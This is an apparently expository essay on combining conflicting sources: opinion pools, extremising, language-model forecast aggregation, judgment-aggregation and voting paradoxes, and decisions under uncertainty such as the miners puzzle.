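The logarithmic pool beats the average source by 12.5 in both rows, and would do so for any other true value. The linear pool gains nothing if the truth is 0, but it is far better if one of the sources was right. The linear pool therefore suits sources that are rival accounts of the world, while the other two rules suit noisy readings of one value.

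### Two doctors and three beds

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized Dempster's rule, which Dempster–Shafer theory uses to combine evidence, with a well-known case of two doctors who examine the same patient. The first doctor gives three illnesses the probabilities 0.99, 0 and 0.01, and the second gives them 0, 0.99 and 0.01. In this case, the rule multiplies the doctors' probabilities for each illness and rescales the products to sum to 1. The products are 0, 0 and 0.0001, so the third illness gets a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The rescaling discards the remaining 0.9999, which measures how much the doctors conflict.

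The logarithmic pool gives the same answer, since the geometric means are 0, 0 and 0.01. The linear pool gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that one expert's zero removes a value from a logarithmic pool, while a linear pool keeps every value that at least one expert considers possible.

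Yet the same arithmetic looks reasonable in an example of Neyman's. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and gives the beds probabilities of 0.04, 49.98 and 49.98 percent. A second expert looks under Bed 2, sees nothing, and gives 49.98, 0.04 and 49.98 percent. The logarithmic pool puts 94.6 percent on Bed 3, which is about right, because the experts have ruled out the other two beds. The linear pool leaves Bed 3 at 49.98 percent, as if the second search had added nothing.

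The two doctors' reports are more surprising together than the two experts' reports. The first expert thinks the monster is equally likely to be under Bed 2 or Bed 3, so there is about an even chance that the second expert will look under Bed 2 and find nothing. The first doctor is 99 percent sure of an illness that the second doctor rules out. If both doctors' probabilities are reliable, they can clash like this only when the patient has the third illness, which happens in at most one of every hundred cases in which the first doctor makes this report. If doctors make serious mistakes more often than that, a mistake is the more likely explanation.

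Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, state the condition that makes the beds answer sensible: both experts must be calibrated, meaning their probabilities match how often things happen. Otherwise, a single expert who gives the true outcome almost no probability can lower the pooled probability too and cause an enormous logarithmic loss.

The medical conclusion is sensitive to small changes in the doctors' reports. If each doctor's 0 is raised to 0.01 percent, with the difference subtracted from that doctor's 0.99, the logarithmic pool gives the third illness only 33 percent. If the 0 is raised to 1 percent, the third illness gets only 5 percent. In the beds example, by contrast, raising the 0.04 percent to 1 percent still leaves Bed 3 at 78 percent. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the doctors meant zero or one in ten thousand, which few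 doctors could say.

### Properties that no rule can combine

A linear pool can make two events dependent even when the sources treat them as independent. Suppose two sources consider events A and B independent, but one gives each event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. The equal linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.5. The sources' probabilities that both events happen are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. If the events were independent in the pooled forecast, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the pooled forecast, learning that A happened should therefore raise the probability of B from 50 to 82 percent.

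In general, the pool's probability for "A and B" exceeds the product of its probabilities for A and B by w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂), where w is the first source's weight and a and b are the sources' probabilities for the two events. The difference is zero only if the sources agree about one of the events or if one source has all the weight. The logarithmic pool preserves independence in this example, giving each of the four possible outcomes for A and B a probability of 0.25.

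The linear pool can also give different results depending on whether the sources are combined before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two sources give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and then both see evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Pooling first gives 0.5, which Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, raises to 0.80. If each source updates first, their probabilities become 0.973 and 0.308, and the pool is 0.64. A rule is externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference. The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 either way. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) cites a theorem that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule in which, apart from the rescaling, an outcome's pooled probability depends only on the sources' probabilities for that outcome.

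But the logarithmic pool is also flawed, because its answer depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. In the weather example, it gave sun 75 percent. If the experts report only "sun" and "no sun", they give sun 60 and 75 percent, and the logarithmic pool gives it just 68 percent, even though neither expert has changed their mind about sun. The linear pool gives 67.5 percent in both cases. Statisticians call this property marginalisation, since adding up the probabilities of finer outcomes gives a marginal probability. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also lists it as a property that the linear pool has and the logarithmic pool lacks.

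No useful rule can have all these properties. Suppose the pooled probability of any event must depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event, which guarantees marginalisation, and must match the sources whenever they all agree. Neyman and Roughgarden's 2021 paper cites a proof that, with three or more outcomes, only linear pools meet both conditions. As the examples show, linear pools break independence and external Bayesianity unless one source has all the weight. A rule with every property would therefore have to be dictatorial, meaning that it simply copies one source. The statisticians Christian Genest and James Zidek reviewed results of this kind in 1986. Majority voting on linked propositions has a related problem.

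One response is that a pool needn't behave like one person's belief. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner replied along these lines in 1983, when defending weighted averages against the objection about independence. There is a good reason to agree with them. If you don't know which source to trust, learning that A happened is evidence for the source that gave A a high probability, and that source also gave B a high probability. The 0.41 describes an onlooker's uncertainty, so it needn't match either source's view of how the events are related.

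The same idea resolves the problem with new evidence. If the evidence has a probability of 0.8 when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 when it is false, the first source's original forecast implies a probability of 0.74 for the evidence, and the second's implies 0.26. If the weights change from one half each to 0.74 and 0.26, the linear pool of the updated forecasts is 0.80, the same as when the forecasts are pooled before updating. This is Bayesian model averaging, in which each source's weight is the probability that it is the correct one. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that the method assumes one of the sources is correct. The method also needs the individual forecasts, because the weights can't be updated from the pooled 0.5 alone.

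In a more recent overview, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that the right rule depends on the situation. They defend linear pooling as a fair procedure, but not as a way to reach the most reasonable belief. For that, they recommend geometric averaging when the sources share the same information, and multiplying the probabilities when each source has private information.

### Calibrated sources, underconfident pool

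A linear pool, or weighted average, of good forecasts tends to be underconfident. Suppose an event happens half the time. Source A has useful information and gives the event a probability of either 90 or 10 percent, while source B has none and always gives 50 percent. Both are calibrated, so when A gives 90 percent, the event happens 90 percent of the time. Pooled with equal weights, the two forecasts give 70 or 30 percent. But the pool gives 70 percent only when A gives 90 percent, so the event happens 90 percent of the time in those cases. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2010 that linear pools of distinct calibrated forecasts are underconfident in general.

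*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) quantifies the pool's underconfidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. When A gives 90 percent and B gives 50 percent, their expected scores are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The pool's expected score would be 0.21 if its 70 percent were accurate, but its actual average is 0.13. The expected score is 0.04 worse than the sources' average and the actual score is 0.04 better. Since 0.04 is also the spread of the two forecasts around their mean, the gap between the pool's expected and actual scores is twice the spread. Krüger proves this for a large family of scores that includes the CRPS. Quantile averaging is typically less underconfident than the linear pool on the CRPS, but it doesn't preserve calibration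 either.

The extra width of a linear pool can be useful when its members are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* reports that the pool may then be better calibrated than its members, which helps explain why it often works in practice. Two sources that regularly forecast N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1) for the same quantity can't both be calibrated, so the extra width of their linear pool is a reasonable correction.

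The usual remedy for underconfidence is extremising, which pushes the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and a common formula multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = d × average of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

For a yes-or-no question, d = 1 gives the logarithmic pool. In the example, A's odds are 9 to 1 and B's are even, so the logarithmic pool gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Setting d = 2 gives the correct 90 percent. The formula pushes probabilities away from 50 percent. If the event usually happens at some other rate, Neyman recommends pushing away from that rate instead.

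The right factor d depends on how much the sources' evidence overlaps. According to Neyman, d should be 1 if the sources all have the same evidence, and it should equal the number of sources if each has separate evidence that is independent given the outcome. This is why two agreeing forecasts can justify a more extreme one. Real cases usually fall in between, and an earlier study that Neyman cites found that a factor of 2 worked well on real forecasts.

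Extremising can also hide a conflict. Suppose one source gives an event 99 percent and another gives it 10 percent. The linear pool is 54.5 percent and the logarithmic pool is 77 percent. Extremising the logarithmic pool with d = √3, a factor Neyman and Roughgarden proposed, gives 89 percent, which looks like the forecast of a group that broadly agrees. *Forecast combinations* cites later work showing that extremising isn't always appropriate.

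### How language-model forecasters pool their samples

Language-model systems that forecast world events mostly use simple pools. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents separately search the news and estimate the probability of an event. On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, a single agent had an average Brier score of 0.1182. The mean of ten agents' forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. Extremising the mean with a factor of √3 lowered the score to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

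This gain probably doesn't come from combining separate evidence, because the ten forecasts come from one system with access to the same news. Even different language models tend to be wrong together, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Alur and colleagues suggest instead that models hedge, giving 60 percent when 85 would be right, probably because of how developers train them on human feedback. In that case, extremising corrects a bias in each forecast and would help even with only one.

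The correction should therefore fail for a model that doesn't hedge, and there is some evidence of this. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested extremising on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. Extremising made the Brier score 1.7 percent worse, while averaging ten runs made it 6.6 percent better. The right correction may also vary by topic. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics, so a single factor can't correct both.

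Extremising can also make related forecasts contradict each other. If three candidates each have a one-third chance of winning an election, extremising by a factor of √3 lowers each chance to 23 percent, so the total is 69 percent when it should be 100. In Yuan and colleagues' test, extremising increased violations of this rule by 28 percent, while averaging ten runs reduced them by 42 percent.

For language models, the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling seems to matter less than the weights. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,121 pairs of forecasters from ForecastBench, each with a stronger third model. With equal weights, the linear pool matched or beat the stronger model for 6.2 percent of pairs and the logarithmic pool for 4.6 percent. With weights fitted to past questions, this rose to 28.1 percent for the linear pool and 7.5 percent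 for the logarithmic pool. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low, but the researchers found that correcting individual models in this way couldn't generally explain the gains.

Fitted rules also did best in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which combined 15 models' forecasts on questions from the prediction market Manifold. They beat every individual model, the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool. Douven then searched for a simple formula that imitated one of the fitted rules, a small neural network. The simplest useful formula measured only how much the models disagreed. A plain average discards that information, since two forecasts of 50 percent have the same mean as forecasts of 10 and 90 percent.

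Some systems use the median, which, unlike an average, is always one of the samples when their number is odd. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) estimates how likely company mergers are to go through and takes the median of five samples to limit the influence of outliers. If three samples give 10 percent and two give 90, the median is 10 percent. That output matches three of the samples but doesn't show that the other two gave a very different answer.

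Alur and colleagues also gave the ten forecasts, with the agents' reasoning, to another language model. It scored 0.1191 when it had to pick the best forecast and 0.1168 when it could write its own probability, both worse than the plain mean. The researchers noticed that such models gave too much weight to outliers. They then had the model identify what the agents disagreed about and search for evidence to settle it. The system replaced the mean only when the model was highly confident in its revision, and the score improved to 0.1125.

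Yuan and colleagues found a similar benefit from using the reasons behind forecasts. They trained a small language model to revise a forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for several related questions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and cut violations of the adding-up rule by 86 percent. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent. A model can detect a conflict between two forecasts from the numbers alone, but it can use the reasoning to find the cause, such as one forecast's reliance on an outdated report.

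## Why can a majority adopt a set of answers that nobody holds?

Like averaging, majority voting can produce a result that nobody holds. The winning answer to each yes-or-no question has supporters, but when a group votes on several questions, nobody may support the whole set of winning answers. Suppose three people vote yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes on three proposals. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, so the result is yes-yes-yes, which nobody chose. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) analyses such cases.

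The voters might not mind if the proposals are unrelated, since each voter got their way on two out of three. But the result is a problem if each proposal is a building project and the town can afford only two. Every voter chose two projects, yet the majority approved all three. Majority voting can combine affordable plans into an unaffordable one, just as averaging can combine safe steering angles around a tree into an unsafe one.

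This can't happen with two proposals, because any two majorities of the same voters share at least one person, who voted for both winning answers. It can happen with three, because three majorities need not have a voter in common. With four, the result can even be the opposite of the most popular ballot. In an example from Brams and colleagues, three of 11 voters reject everything. The other eight each support three proposals, and each proposal is opposed by two of those eight. Every proposal passes by six votes to five, although nobody voted for all four. Scarsini (1998), in *A strong paradox of multiple elections*, showed that all the combinations close to the winning one can also have no votes.

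Voting on the proposals one at a time, so that people can react to earlier results, doesn't fully solve the problem. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) showed that when voters act strategically, no order of voting can completely prevent such paradoxes. People could vote on whole packages instead, but even ten yes-or-no proposals make 1,024 packages.

### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a sharper version of the problem in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, use their example of three judges:

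| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the law that all three accept, so no judge could endorse them. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion.

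Majority voting is hard to fault on a single question. In a companion paper, List and Pettit cite a 1952 theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May, which shows that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets a few attractive conditions, such as giving every vote equal weight. Problems arise when a group applies it to linked questions.

List and Pettit proved that other rules have the same trouble. They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least the propositions P, Q, "P and Q", and "not both P and Q". No rule can meet all of these conditions:

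- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member's own judgments meet the last three conditions on this list.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap ballots.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Completeness: for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation.
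- Consistency: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: the group accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others it accepts.

Most of the proof follows from the judges' table. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant broke it". Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it, so the court must treat equally popular propositions alike. P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, P and Q imply "P and Q", which contradicts "not both". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But that implies P, which the court has rejected.

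The proof extends to larger odd-sized groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to P, to Q and to "not both", so the three remain equally supported. If half the members of an even-sized group accept "P and Q" and the other half accept "not both", these two propositions also have equal support. The group must then accept both of them, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. The proof doesn't depend on a 50 percent threshold, so requiring two-thirds or unanimity doesn't avoid the problem.

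### Testing the ways out

Any procedure that avoids contradictions must therefore give up at least one condition.

| Procedure | Condition given up | Result for the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion | Systematicity | Liable |
| Vote on the conclusion only | Completeness and systematicity | Not liable, with no finding on contract or breach |
| Choose the nearest consistent set of answers | Systematicity | A three-way tie |
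| Require more than two-thirds support | Completeness | No finding on anything |
| Let one judge decide | Anonymity | That judge's opinion |
| Allow only certain patterns of disagreement | Universal domain | Does not apply |

Voting on the premises gives the court a coherent set of reasons, but it can impose a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three workers who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different premise, so every premise passes by two votes to one. The group gives up the pay rise, although all three oppose it. People may also disagree about which questions are the premises, since some are surer of the conclusion and reason backwards from it.

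Premise voting also rewards tactical votes. Judge 1 thinks there was no breach and wants the defendant to go free. If Judge 1 falsely votes that there was no valid contract, the majority on that premise changes and the defendant goes free. Dietrich and List (2026) prove in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the only rules immune to this kind of manipulation decide each question from the votes on that question alone. Premise voting gives up this feature to avoid contradictions.

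If the judges vote only on liability, they find the defendant not liable by two votes to one. But the court can't explain that verdict, because its majorities on the premises imply that the defendant is liable. This matters for any body that has to justify its decisions, such as a promotions committee.

A distance-based procedure looks for the consistent set of answers that disagrees least with the ballots. Let d(S, Sᵢ) be the number of questions on which a set S differs from member i's set. The group chooses the consistent set with the smallest total

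d(S, S₁) + … + d(S, Sₙ).

Four sets of answers are consistent with contract law. Judge 3's set differs from each of the other judges' sets on two questions, for a total of 4 differences. Judge 1's and Judge 2's sets each have a total of 4 as well, and answering "no" to every question gives 5. The procedure therefore leaves only the three judges' own sets, which are tied, so a tie-break has to settle the verdict.

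Averaging the tied opinions would undo this. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) averages tied sets when summarising film reviews with this method. For the judges, the average would be two-thirds "yes" on contract, two-thirds on breach and one-third on liability. Those are the original vote shares, and rounding them brings back the contradiction.

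The procedure also enforces only the constraints written into its rules. In the town's vote, the set of answers nearest to the three ballots is yes-yes-yes if the rules leave out the budget. With the budget included, the three voters' own plans tie.

A high threshold guarantees consistency in a different way. If there are k questions, the group accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. Fewer than 1/k of the members reject each accepted answer, so the members who reject at least one can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore holds all the accepted answers. However, many questions go unanswered. With three questions, support must exceed two-thirds, so the judges would settle nothing.

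The last way to avoid a set of answers that nobody holds is to limit how people disagree. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, describes a condition called unidimensional alignment. It holds if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no". In an odd-sized group, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's answers match that person's.

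The three judges can't form such a line, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of its two ends. If Judge 2 also denied the breach, the order 3, 1, 2 would work, and the court would adopt Judge 1's opinion.

List and Pettit mention discussion as one way a group might reach such a pattern, though they cite doubts about whether it makes people's views converge. The evidence from language models is not encouraging. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) drew on 1,980 runs in which five language-model agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. Their discussions were comparable to human deliberation on measures such as respect and justification, but produced little gain in intersubjective consistency, which is roughly how far participants who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. The gains were mostly on tractable questions rather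 than ethical disputes. This is only indirect evidence about the dilemma, because the measure doesn't count contradictions in a panel's majority answers.

### Linked numbers

The same problem affects numerical estimates. Dietrich and List give an example of three experts who forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
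|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's GDP figure equals their output per worker times their number of workers, but the combined figures don't satisfy this equation. Multiplying the median output per worker by the median number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, and multiplying the means gives 3,090 billion. If GDP were the sum of the two quantities instead of their product, the means would be consistent, because the mean of sums is the sum of means, but the medians could still be inconsistent.

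The panel could take the medians of two quantities and calculate the third from them, which is premise voting with numbers. The result then depends on which two it chooses. Multiplying the medians for output per worker and workers puts GDP at 2,756 billion euros. Using the medians for GDP and workers keeps GDP at 2,900 billion but raises output per worker to about 111,500 euros.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule avoids this without some other drawback. Their theorem applies whenever at least three questions have a link that doesn't reduce to links between pairs. No rule can then meet all six of these conditions: accept every consistent set of estimates, always return a consistent set, treat the members equally, treat any two rival sets of answers alike, decide each question separately, and keep its result when another member comes to agree with it. Medians meet every condition except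 always returning a consistent set. Means also fail the last condition: if half a group says 10 and half says 20, the mean is 15, but it rises when someone switches from 10 to 15.

### Rankings that go in a circle

The best-known voting paradox has the same structure as the town's vote. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank three options A-B-C, C-A-B and B-C-A. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

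We can treat each ranking as answers to three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? The voters' answers are yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, the same ballots as in the town. A majority answers "yes" to each question, and that combination isn't a ranking. Brams and colleagues prove that every Condorcet cycle, written this way, is a paradox of multiple elections. With four or more options, the paradox can also occur without a cycle.

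They illustrate this with the US House of Representatives' 1846 votes on the Wilmot Proviso, which would have banned slavery in land acquired from Mexico. According to a later reconstruction of members' preferences, the House preferred funding a settlement with the ban to funding one without it, by 93 to 79. It preferred funding one without the ban to doing nothing, by about 130 to 42, but it also preferred doing nothing to funding one with the ban, by 107 to 65.

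Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, shows that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose a finite group of at least two voters ranks at least three options, and a rule turns every possible combination of their rankings into one group ranking without cycles. Suppose also that, for any two options A and B, the rule places A above B whenever every voter does, and that the order of A and B in the group ranking depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Then one voter is a dictator, meaning that whenever this voter strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking places the preferred option higher.

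Rules without a dictator usually avoid Arrow's impossibility result by letting other options affect the comparison of A and B. One example is the Borda count, which scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that reward-model training often implicitly follows the Borda count. Logical links between propositions can also force dictatorship. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends such results to statements about what is possible or necessary.

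### How often it happens

In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 state propositions. Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots and found that none matched the winning combination. But there are 268 million possible combinations of "yes" and "no", so over 99 percent of them were bound to get no votes. Three related bond issues for environmental projects are better evidence. Majorities approved two and rejected the other, but fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen that combination. About 26 percent had voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

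In 1993, the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18 percent of members voted for both. Elections seem to produce fewer such results. Brams and colleagues compared presidential results with Senate or House results in five election years. The winning pair of parties was the most popular pair in eight of the ten comparisons and the second most popular in the other two. But they had to treat whole states or districts as single voters, which hides many split ballots.

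In a simple model of the discursive dilemma, three judges each decide contract and breach by separate coin tosses. Their majorities contradict each other in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9 percent. In a very large court, this rises to about 25 percent. Both premises win a majority about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges accept both, so a majority almost never finds liability.

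Dietrich and List prove that contradictions become rare in large groups if members judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right on every question, including the conclusion. Suppose the defendant is liable, and each judge has a 60 percent chance of being right about each premise. Only 36 percent of the judges will then accept both premises. A large court will almost certainly contradict itself by accepting each premise and rejecting liability, and voting on the premises gives the right verdict. The contradiction becomes less likely as the court grows only if each judge is right about each premise more than about 71 percent of the time. Samples from one language model also violate the independence condition, because they share the model's biases.

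### Agreement for opposite reasons

The three workers all opposed giving up their pay rise, but each for a different reason. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argues that an outside observer has no reason to defer to it. In one of the paper's examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the country's traditional way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. The two groups can't both be right about the bridge's effects, so building it will disappoint at least one of them.

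Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. For a man with probability p of winning, the expected value of fighting is

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is positive if p is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. Each man is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both want to fight. But their chances can't add up to 170 percent, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

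Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, for an average of −2. A group that averaged both the men's beliefs and their values would therefore call off the duel, though both men want to fight. Here the output that no source endorses seems better than the one they agree on. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

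### Combining beliefs and values

The duel casts doubt on the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin describes a theorem showing that this principle conflicts with another plausible demand, that the group maximise expected utility as each member does. This means weighting the value of each option's possible results by their probabilities and choosing the option with the highest total. The group has its own probabilities and values, but if the members differ enough in both, the Pareto principle forces the group to copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a stronger version of the principle, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no rule for setting the group's probabilities and values satisfies both demands.

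One could drop the demand that a group choose as a single rational person would, and Mongin notes that this demand needs its own defence. But most writers on the theorem reject the Pareto principle instead, and spurious unanimity gives them a separate reason to do so. The proof relies on applying the principle to at least one case of spurious unanimity, so it fails if those cases are excluded.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore apply the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the results. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's values are a weighted sum of the members' values and its probabilities are a linear pool of theirs. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

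In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test. A unanimous preference counts only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no single probability gives both men more than an 83 percent chance of winning. A trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers pears passes because it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken.

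Mongin argues that even unanimous beliefs don't always deserve deference. Suppose 10 percent of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer who knows all this asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Both say 10 percent. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90 percent, so both must have drawn white. The observer should therefore be certain that the number is even, although both people think this is unlikely and any average of their answers would be 10 percent.

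If the two people heard each other's answers, they would reach the same conclusion and change their minds. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the related objection that the restricted principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can bind a group to a unanimous preference that every member would abandon after pooling their private information.

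## When is an answer that no source proposed the right one?

An output that no source endorses can be the right one. The two duellists would be better off if someone overruled them, and the observer of the urn is right to be certain of something both people doubt. Someone who has to act without knowing which source is right may do best with an action that every source considers second best.

The usual example is a mining accident. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) traces it through the philosopher Derek Parfit to a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

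| | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft saves the most miners in expectation, although it is second best wherever the miners are. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, concludes that one ought to do it even though it is "certain to be objectively wrong", meaning that someone who knew all the facts would do something else. But if blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, blocking one of them would be better, because it would save five in expectation.

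A rescuer who thinks the shafts equally likely would endorse blocking neither, so this is not yet a case where every source rejects the compromise. Suppose the rescuers rely on two surveyors, one 95 percent sure of shaft A and the other 95 percent sure of shaft B. Each surveyor expects to save 9.5 miners by blocking the shaft they favour and 9 by blocking neither, so each would block that shaft. If the rescuers trust the surveyors equally, a linear pool gives each shaft a probability of 50 percent. Blocking neither is then clearly the best choice, although both surveyors advise against it.

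### Combine the beliefs, then choose

The rescuers reached that answer by combining the surveyors' probabilities and then comparing the results of each action. If they had averaged the recommended actions instead, they would have put half the sandbags at each shaft. That might work as well as blocking neither, or both walls might collapse. Averaging the actions finds a good hedge only by luck, because the average doesn't depend on how many miners each action would save. If blocking neither shaft saved only four miners, the rescuers should block one, but the average would still split the sandbags.

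Rankings don't contain enough information either. The surveyor who favours A ranks the options "A, neither, B" and the other ranks them in reverse, whether blocking neither saves nine or four (so long as both surveyors are nearly certain), so the Borda count ties all three options in both cases. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argues that knowing what would be best given all the facts yields only a ranking of the options, while a decision under uncertainty also depends on how much better or worse they are. Speeding through a blind junction is wrong even when very probably no car is coming, but it might be fine if the only hazard were a puddle.

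The best hedge can lie outside the range of the recommendations. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, quotes a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A. If one colleague recommended B and another C, a vote could only select B or C, and averaging would give John half a dose of each.

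Averaging recommendations works when the loss is squared error. Each source's best number is then its own mean, and the mean of a linear pool is the weighted average of the sources' means, so combining the recommendations gives the same answer as combining the beliefs. The cases of the miners, the drugs and the tree in the road don't have losses of this kind. A driver who suspects a hidden hazard on one side of the tree, but doesn't know which side, should probably brake, and no mixture of left and right turns amounts to braking.

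### Objections to the hedge

Objectivists hold that one ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. Fred Feldman, whom Mason cites, accepts that in a case like Jill's, the right drug is the one that would in fact work best. Mason grants that the example alone can't refute someone who accepts this. But Jill can't follow the objectivist's instruction. G. E. Moore suggested that people may act on what is probably best, but Kolodny and MacFarlane point out that this doesn't help the rescuers either, because they know for certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best option. Someone combining conflicting sources is in the same position and needs a rule they can follow before the facts are known.

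Kolodny and MacFarlane agree with Andrić that the rescuers should block neither shaft, but they disagree about what is wrong with a tempting argument for blocking one. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A. If they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in one or the other, so we ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane find the premises acceptable, so they reject modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", for conditionals like these. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić keeps the rule and rejects the two conditionals in the sense that the argument needs.

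The surveyors agree only on the words "block a shaft", since each would be horrified to see the other's version carried out. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) replies to two philosophers who argue that one objectively ought to block a shaft, even though it would be irrational to try. The paper argues that this doesn't follow from the claim that one ought to block the right shaft, because "block a shaft" also covers blocking the wrong one, which would kill everyone.

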